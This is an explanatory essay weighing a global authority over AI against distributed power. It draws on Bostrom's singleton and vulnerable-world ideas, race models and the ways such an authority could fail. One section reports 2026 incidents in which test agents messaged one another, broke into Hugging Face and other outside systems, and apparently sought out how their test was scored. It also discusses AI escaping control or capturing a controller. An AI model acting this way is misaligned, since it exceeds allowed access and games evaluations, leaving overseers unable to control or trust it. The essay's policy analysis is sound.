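# Is a global authority over AI worth its own risks? Decision rules for a choice between central control and distributed risk

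## What a global authority over AI would be, and when it would be a singleton

A global authority over artificial intelligence (AI) would be a body with the power to stop anyone in the world from developing dangerous AI systems. No such body exists. People who want one worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Some researchers and company heads believe that a superintelligence could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth. If many states and companies can build such a system, caution by most of them does not protect against one that goes ahead.

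The authority could fail too. It might miss a project it exists to stop, or people might seize it and use its powers for their own ends, and a body strong enough to stop every AI project on Earth might be too strong for anyone to remove. The choice is therefore between two risks. A central controller, meaning a global authority able to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, might fail. In a distributed world, where several states, companies or AI systems hold power and none can overrule all the others, one of them might cause the catastrophe.

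How central control compares with distributed risk depends a good deal on how much power the authority has, and people use "global authority" for anything from a voluntary pledge to a machine that governs the world.

### Bostrom's definition

The usual term for the extreme case is "singleton", which Nick Bostrom uses for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers, according to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

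The agency in this definition need not be good or human. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Some of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could have the same effect. If its followers favour one another, then once enough people follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

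A world government in the ordinary sense is only one possible kind of singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of the planet. A singleton also need not be uniform or heavily bureaucratic. It could contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it from day to day.

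All these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all parties held back but none can count on the others to do so. Bostrom lists arms races first. He also mentions a single state or group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else. A race to build superintelligence could involve both, which is why the idea appeals to people who worry about AI. Its main drawback, in his words, is that "all the eggs are in one basket".

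Bostrom thought Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, though he called the question open. If it does, a world without central control is temporary, and people choosing between that world and a global authority are partly choosing which singleton they get and when.

### A scale of authority

Much of the work on AI safety concerns one system at a time: how to make an AI do what its makers intend, or how to confine it. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, called such measures local, and objected that they do nothing about a dangerous AI that somebody builds elsewhere. Global solutions, in their sense, affect any potential AI in the world. They sorted these into four groups, according to how many AI systems would eventually exist:

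- No AI: a ban, or some other obstacle, keeps everyone from building advanced AI.
- One AI: the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
- A net of AIs acting as police: many AIs balance one another and together prevent any rogue system from taking over.
- Humans inside AI: people augment themselves with AI or become part of it.

Ranking authorities by what they can do to a developer that refuses to comply helps more with the choice between a controller and a distributed world. Six forms of authority, from weakest to strongest, cover most proposals.

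| Form of authority | What happens to a developer that refuses | Who can still overrule the authority or walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Loss of reputation at most | Every signatory |
| Inspectorate without force | Inspectors report the breach to governments | Every state, by refusing entry or ignoring the report |
| Treaty ban enforced by states | Member states respond with export controls, sanctions or, at the limit, military force | Any state strong enough to bear the penalties |
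| Agency with its own force | The agency shuts the project down | The member states, if they keep control of its money and its forces |
| Sole AI developer | The developer uses its lead to keep rivals from catching up | Its owners or government, for as long as they can control what it builds |
| AI that polices other AIs | The policing AI finds the project and disables it | Whoever can switch the policing AI off, if anyone can |

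The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Turchin and colleagues imagine a similar United Nations (UN) agency for AI, which would provide safety protocols, demand openness and carry out inspections, and in exchange would give its members access to one another's recent results. It is uncertain how well inspectors could do this for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys the available methods and argues that several incomplete ones could together form an effective regime. It also warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. Inspectors can only detect violations, so other bodies must enforce the rules. Turchin and colleagues point out that when the IAEA fails, a coalition of states has to act, with sanctions (as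 against Iran and North Korea) or military intervention (as in Iraq).

A treaty ban makes that action by states part of the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one. A coalition of states would restrict research that contributes to more capable general AI but allow safe systems with narrow uses. Members would look for covert violations. For open ones, they would rely on keeping the necessary technology out of other hands (nonproliferation) and on enforcement measures agreed in advance. States would build up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, and it would last only until AI development stopped being catastrophically dangerous.

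Turchin and colleagues doubted that an arrangement like the IAEA's would be fast or strict enough for AI. They argued that an effective UN-backed agency would need much tighter and faster control, as well as authority to use force, possibly including cyber weapons or even nuclear weapons. They concluded that such an agency would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". This follows fairly directly from the task, because the agency cannot stop a government's AI project within weeks if that government can refuse its order and suffer nothing worse than sanctions.

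The two strongest forms, a sole developer and a policing AI, rely on AI. The sole developer could be a company, a state or an international project, which Turchin and colleagues call an "AI CERN" after the European physics laboratory. Its monopoly would matter politically once it gave the developer a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or power large enough to allow complete world domination. The policing AI could be one system, such as an "AI nanny" that watches the globe but cannot improve itself, or the net of many AIs in the list above.

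### When the authority becomes a singleton

An authority becomes a singleton when nobody can overrule or remove it. On the scale above, the agency with its own force is the earliest form that can reach this point, and it does not have to. A national police force can arrest anyone in the country, yet a parliament can dissolve it. In the same way an AI agency might have the right and the means to close any data centre on Earth while its member states kept the power to cut its budget, recall its forces or wind it up. Such an agency would be a central controller and no singleton. (If the member states acted as one permanent body with the last word on everything, that body would resemble Bostrom's world republic, and the agency would be one of its departments.)

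The position in between may be hard to maintain. To stop a great power from building superintelligence, the agency must be able to overcome that state's resistance, and the same means would help the agency resist if that state tried to abolish it. A rival superintelligence is also the most plausible threat to the agency's supremacy, so by preventing one, the agency would acquire much of the first power in Bostrom's definition without seeking it. Member states could guard against this by staffing the agency's forces with national contingents that obey their own governments. But each large contributor could then shield its own AI project, and the agency would be weakest against the states most able to build superintelligence.

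Bostrom's definition also requires control over the major features of the domain, and an agency with a mandate only for AI would not control taxes or borders, for example. Its control in practice would depend on what it had to restrict. Turchin and colleagues list the scarce goods that an authority might limit to prevent AI: supercomputers, programmers, knowledge of how to build AI, chip factories, internet access and electricity. Chip factories are the scarcest, with about 200 in the world when they wrote, but closing them would work only indirectly, because the world may already have enough computers. An authority that only licensed chip factories would govern one industry, but one that had to ration electricity and internet access would control major features of every economy, even if its formal mandate covered only AI.

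A coalition that enforces a treaty ban is not a singleton as long as a strong member can leave. The ban might spread in a similar way to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code if states outside it did worse than states inside. Even then, it would forbid only one activity and leave governments free to disagree about everything else. That is much less coordination across world society than Bostrom had in mind.

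Whether a sole developer is a singleton could change over time. States might license a single project and be able to shut it down on the day it opens, but they might not be able to after it has built a superintelligence. Bostrom regarded a decisive lead in AI as a plausible route to a singleton because the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. A single policing AI that nobody can switch off is clearly a singleton. A net of AIs is a less clear case. The world is still distributed if no AI in the net can overrule all the others, but if the AIs reliably act as one against every challenger, they begin to look like a single agency in Bostrom's broad sense.

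### Where the proposals of 2026 stand

None of the main proposals from governments and campaigners in 2026 would create a singleton, and most would not create a central controller either.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is at the bottom of the scale. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories did not accept a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces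 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

The dialogue between the United States and China has little more power, though it involves the two states whose agreement any global authority would most need. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two sides would meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then said he expected an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more communication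 and coordination on AI safety, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent named no inspectors and no penalty for a breach. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and three days before the summit his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

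Some heads of government want to go one step further, to an inspectorate. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They called on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A body with these powers could call a meeting about a dangerous project but could not end it. The call itself has no binding force and creates no agency, and neither the United States nor China was among its first signatories, according to Hindustan Times'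 *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The day after the call was published, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Anthony Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. His own demands were for measures that each country would enforce at home, such as licences for AI developers and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

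Calls for a treaty ban on superintelligence rank highest on the scale. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for one in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Governments in the agreement would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on their territory, and would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He believes they could enforce this because the supply chain is so narrow. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that make them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible to satellites. Miotti adds that within a few years, better algorithms and hardware could reduce the resources needed so much that monitoring becomes impossible. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti,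 2026) renewed the call in September.

Miotti's plan leaves the means of enforcement with the states, so the ban would not create a singleton. Whether it would amount to a central controller depends on whether the penalties could stop a determined great power. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and North Korea is far weaker than the United States or China.

Governments are still some way from binding rules even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than AI as a whole. UN talks on these weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, but their proposal failed, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree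 to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Turchin and colleagues expected a forceful agency to get little or no support unless a spectacular accident happened first. Their example was an AI-based virus that hacks hundreds of aircraft and crashes them into nuclear power plants. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI, were far milder, and the leaders who responded to such incidents asked for standards and verification. Their response is consistent with the prediction, but it gives little idea of what governments would agree to after something worse.

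### Two meanings of "guaranteed"

Nobody is close to building a central controller, so to compare one with a distributed world, we have to suppose that it exists. People sometimes call this a "guaranteed" controller, which can mean two things. One is that the controller is certain to exist, in that governments have set it up and its reach is worldwide. The other is that it is certain to work, so that it stops every dangerous project and nobody ever turns it against the people it protects. When we ask whether a global authority is worth its own risks, we assume that it will exist but that it might fail or be misused.

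Assuming that the controller already exists leaves out the harm involved in creating it, which could be large. Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force, in a world where opponents have significant powers, could be damaging and risky, as could trying to prevent one. Anybody deciding today whether to campaign for a controller would have to take that harm into account. It still makes sense to compare the two worlds first, because if the controller would be the worse choice even if it could be created without war or other harm, there is no reason to create it.

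People who draft schemes for a global authority do not claim that it would be certain to work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is hard to predict how successful its measures would be. This uncertainty is easy to miss when someone argues that only a global authority could guarantee safety from AI. They may be right that a distributed world offers no guarantee, but it does not follow that a world with the authority offers one.

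### The parts of the decision

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, describes a problem like this in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option open to the chooser, here to install the controller or to leave the world distributed. A state of the world is a fact that the chooser does not know and that the choice does not affect, such as whether the controller has a fatal flaw, or whether some company, if nobody stopped it, would build a superintelligence that escapes control. An act and a state together determine an outcome. Each state has a probability, and each outcome has a value, a number for how good or bad it would be. A state can matter a great deal under one act and not at all under the other. For example, a flaw in the controller does harm only if the controller is installed.

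## How a world without a central controller can fail

People who want a central controller argue that a distributed world is likely to cause its own catastrophe. Their opponents reply that the many actors in such a world also build its defences.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for the fact that nobody has drawn one yet, and points out that people cannot un-invent a technology.

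His main example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have such weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know that it would be hard to use in a weapon. Suppose sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Any science student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

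The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
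- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Civilization might recover from that, so his hypothesis could be true even in a world that never suffers an existential catastrophe. He sorts vulnerabilities into four types.

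| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual causes it | Easy nuclear weapons | Very close policing of individuals in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Global governance that binds states |
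| 2b | Very many actors each do slight damage because it pays | Far worse global warming | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| 0 | Even well-coordinated actors miss a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone with the technology exercises it |

Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence could belong to Type 2a, because the leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to a rival that takes greater risks. If small groups could one day build such systems cheaply, the danger would become Type 1, and an authority would have to watch individuals as well as data centres. In a Type 0 case, where the best experts wrongly believe a system is safe, a central controller would probably approve it too.

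Bostrom doubts that milder remedies would be enough. He argues that ending all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate permanently. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology makes it easy for individuals or small groups to devastate civilization. He guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use it that way, might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%, because estimates of how many such people it would take vary by several orders of magnitude. That leaves policing and global governance. In the most extreme form of policing, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the recordings. If the tag cost about $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of world output.

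Waiting to act until a danger is obvious might not work. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A new danger might leave governments only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance system or an international institution.

Bostrom argues that very effective policing and global governance would stabilize most vulnerabilities, which is a reason to want them. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says whether it is true is an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether this reason outweighs the dangers of such policing and governance, including despotism.

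### Many small chances

Part of the case against distributed power is simple arithmetic. Suppose that n actors each have a probability p of causing the catastrophe over some period, and that their failures are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a given actor avoids the catastrophe is 1 − p. The probability that all of them avoid it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the total risk is

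1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that each actor's risk, p, is 1%. The combined risk is then 4.9% for five actors, 18.2% for twenty, and 63.4% for a hundred. Risk also accumulates over time. If five actors each take a new 1% risk every year, their combined risk reaches the same 63.4% after twenty years.

Real actors' risks are not independent, because AI companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. If advanced AI turns out to be hard to control, it will be hard for all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is hard to control. If it is, each actor has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, and if it is not, nobody causes it. Each actor's risk is still 1% overall, but the total risk can no longer exceed 10%, however many actors there are.

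| Number of actors | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk with the shared cause | Total risk if all fail or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |

With the shared cause, the total risk can't exceed 10%, however many actors there are, because there is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless. A critic of distributed power who uses the formula without considering correlation will overstate the risk, by a lot if there are many actors.

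Correlation has drawbacks too. Several actors may fail at once, just when they are most needed to make up for each other's failures. One actor's failure is also evidence that the others are more likely to fail. In the example, the risk for each of the others rises from 1% to 10% after the first failure.

The formula also holds p fixed as n changes. If five companies divide work that one would otherwise have done, each may run a smaller risk than the single company would have. But competition gives each of them a reason to be less careful, which tends to raise its risk.

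### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence on correlation comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents at two leading laboratories accessed outside systems without authorization. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, independently investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They apparently did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

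Setting n to 1,200 in the formula, one for each agent at OpenAI, would have misjudged the risk. The agents could communicate, and hundreds of them did the same forbidden thing together, so they behaved more like one actor than like 1,200. The two companies were not independent either. They were competitors with separate staff and separate models, yet they had the same kind of failure in the same kind of test within a few months. A shared cause, such as similar training or similar testing habits, could plausibly explain this, and a third laboratory that works in the same way should raise its estimate of its own risk. But two companies are too few to measure the correlation, and the disclosures may have come close together partly because one company's trouble prompted another to search its records.

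We cannot infer from the incidents how likely a catastrophe is. The agents were taking tests that called for hacking, and they attacked the wrong targets. Neither company lost control of a system for good. To estimate p from the rate of break-ins, we would need to know what fraction of them could grow into something that nobody could stop, and no one has observed that.

Having several independent organizations also helped. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If one organization had run both the agents and the systems they broke into, it might have been slower to notice the attack or less willing to disclose it.

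### Actors who mean well

Distributed power can go wrong even if everybody wants what is best for humanity. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. Each member honestly estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the step still happens if even one member mistakenly estimates it as positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

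In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good, even without malice or greed. By the formula above, the chance that at least one agent takes the step is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

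Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner there, Thomas Austin, released a few, thinking they would do little harm, and rabbits became the country's most notorious pest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that even AI developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The curse makes dangerous AI projects too likely, but it can also stop good things from happening, such as agreements against those projects. If a treaty needs every state to ratify it, the state most pessimistic about it can block it alone, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A plan for a global authority that required universal consent would have this problem.

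A controller could remove the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies that leave power with the members. The members could share their evidence before anyone acts. Each could require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, because its choice matters only if the others have declined. (In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four.) They could also agree to abide by a majority vote, which in the model does nearly as well as a perfectly informed decision-maker. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because only one person's errors would then count. A controller would remove it for the same reason. In the example, it would take the harmful step 16% of the time, against 58% for five agents deciding independently, but giving it the decision does not make its judgment any better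 than theirs.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history may not support more conformity. Mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now recognize as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. The paper suggests that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on the paper's concession about history. For AI, the historical record is also limited because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it cannot show how often freedom to act alone would lead to one that humanity does not survive.

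### Races

Companies and states also have selfish reasons to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

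Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also reduces its expected payoff by ε/n, because it adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. As n grows, each team loses less by cutting safety, because it is less likely to win.

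The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity set at 0.5. The higher μ is, the more skill matters and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
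| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When everyone knows everyone's capability, how safely the leader works depends on its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams.

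In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, which counts against the idea that openness makes AI safer. But the model does not include agreements. Rivals who agree to slow down together need to know whether the others are complying, and Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain.

In an illustrative model by the economist Gan, three competing laboratories race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan assumes the 75% figure and treats it as the top of a range, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers. The laboratories go faster than they would under the rule because each keeps the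 whole advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Extra competitors make each laboratory race harder, even if the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of laboratories. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

A central controller could impose such a rule, but Gan's model also contains a remedy that needs no controller. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He admits that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals. Publication would slow the race, but it could also raise n by putting the technology within reach of many more people.

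In some models, rivals race only under certain conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers are each either always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe developer has less than about a 52% chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is that both are unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is that both are safe, and in between, either outcome can persist once established. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms with equal technology pause if that technology is slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but race if it is far beyond. Rivals may therefore hold back without a central controller if the danger is large and they recognize it in time. Recognizing the danger may not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could accept a double-digit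 risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

### Failures without a culprit

A world without a central controller can also deteriorate slowly, without an accident or an attack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

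Something similar could happen to digital minds, if people create them and they end up doing most of the world's work. Minds that worked harder or copied themselves more readily would displace the rest, and traits with no competitive use would disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, consciousness might disappear because it gave no competitive advantage. Assadi uses the term "value erosion" for a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competition. An evolutionary future need not be that bad, and he leaves open how good or bad it would be.

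Assadi thinks that any of three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let communities ignore competitive pressure. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least the probability that none of the three appears. For example, if each has an even chance of appearing given that the previous ones have not, that probability is one in eight. Only a world government could be a central controller, so value erosion is a reason to want one only to the extent that coordination and defence seem unlikely to prevent it. Assadi adds that trying to stop value erosion might increase other risks.

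Competition may decide less than this argument assumes. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, and countries with other policies have not displaced them. Assadi replies that today's wealth and rapid technological change may have weakened competitive selection only temporarily.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process that begins with ordinary adoption of AI. States have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as employees and customers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. People may keep their votes but gradually lose influence over what institutions do. Each decision to hand over a little more control could be sensible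 by itself, because a company that insisted on human managers would lose business and a state that kept humans in charge of everything might fall behind its rivals. The paper argues that the result could be an irreversible loss of human control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever seized power.

People might notice gradual disempowerment in time to change the law, and their ownership of the machines might keep institutions responsive to them. But those protections depend partly on people's political influence, which gradual disempowerment would weaken. A central controller might not help. It could shut down a project that was about to produce a dangerous superintelligence, but gradual disempowerment may not involve such a project. To prevent it, the controller would need a much larger mandate to regulate how every economy uses AI.

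### Many actors, many defences

Defenders of open technological progress accept Bostrom's urn but add that a later technology can make an earlier one safe. For example, vaccines or better protective equipment could blunt an engineered disease, with no need to watch every laboratory. If each black ball has at least one such antidote, they argue, humanity should draw widely and fast. When many people draw at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before or with the danger. If there is time to respond after a danger appears, faster research also shortens the wait for the antidote.

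Drawing widely helps more when people can draw a larger share of the urn at once. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one danger and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the danger still comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote about 45% of the time. They would have to draw fifty at a time to reduce this to about 25%. With ten dangers, each with its own antidote, and one ball drawn at a time, the chance that every antidote comes out before its danger is about one in a thousand. Drawing widely therefore offers little protection if a black ball destroys civilization at once, and the argument for it has to rest on people having time to respond.

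The assumption that every danger has an antidote is also hard to justify. Supporters infer it from the belief that a world with all possible technologies would be safe, but Bostrom warns that even then, destruction may be easier than defence. More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, there is no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, and people have relied instead on deterrence, treaties and the scarcity of the materials. Bostrom also counts institutions as technologies, so the antidote to some danger might be a global authority.

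An antidote to an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be ready before the system escaped, because afterwards there might be nobody able to develop one. Faster research would help if it improved safety methods as quickly as it improved AI. In Gan's model, if danger comes only from having a given system in use, and safety knowledge grows with time, slower development just prolongs the exposure. In the model's main case, danger also comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows, and slower development reduces the risk by giving researchers time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive. The two camps therefore disagree partly about facts, namely where the danger comes from and whether safety research needs time or better AI.

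The antidote argument is stronger as a warning about clumsy regulation. Regulators can rarely tell in advance which research will prove dangerous, and a ban might stop the antidote along with the threat. Law-abiding laboratories would be the first to comply, leaving the research to those that ignore the ban. The same critics claim that a global state would raise existential risk overall.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more selective approach, which he calls defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, clean indoor air and rapid vaccine production, and should prefer those that do not depend on a central authority. If defence is easy, communities can protect themselves and live by their own values, which is also the third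 of Assadi's conditions. Unlike the antidote model, this approach does not require progress in general to be safe. Bostrom similarly recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but says this cannot solve the problem where protection is much harder to develop than destruction.

Superintelligence may be such a case, and Buterin has made some allowance for it. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments could require a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare.

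## How a central controller can fail

A central controller could stop a race to superintelligence and overrule a reckless developer, but it could also fail in several ways, which have different causes and need different safeguards.

| Failure | How it happens | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | People or AI systems take over the controller and use it for their own ends | States or citizens, if they can still remove the controller |
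| Honest error | The controller acts in good faith but makes a bad decision that applies everywhere | The controller itself, if it notices and admits the mistake |
| Leak | The controller fails to stop the AI catastrophe it exists to prevent | Nobody, if a superintelligence has escaped control for good |
| Collapse | The controller breaks up after states have disarmed or stopped preparing for dangerous AI | States, if they can rebuild their defences in time |
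| War or sabotage during set-up | States that expect to lose power attack before the controller is strong enough to stop them | The survivors, if the war leaves them able to |

One failure can cause another. A faction that captured the controller might rush its own AI project and cause a leak, and a struggle over who runs the controller could end in collapse. Adding the five probabilities would therefore count some disasters twice.

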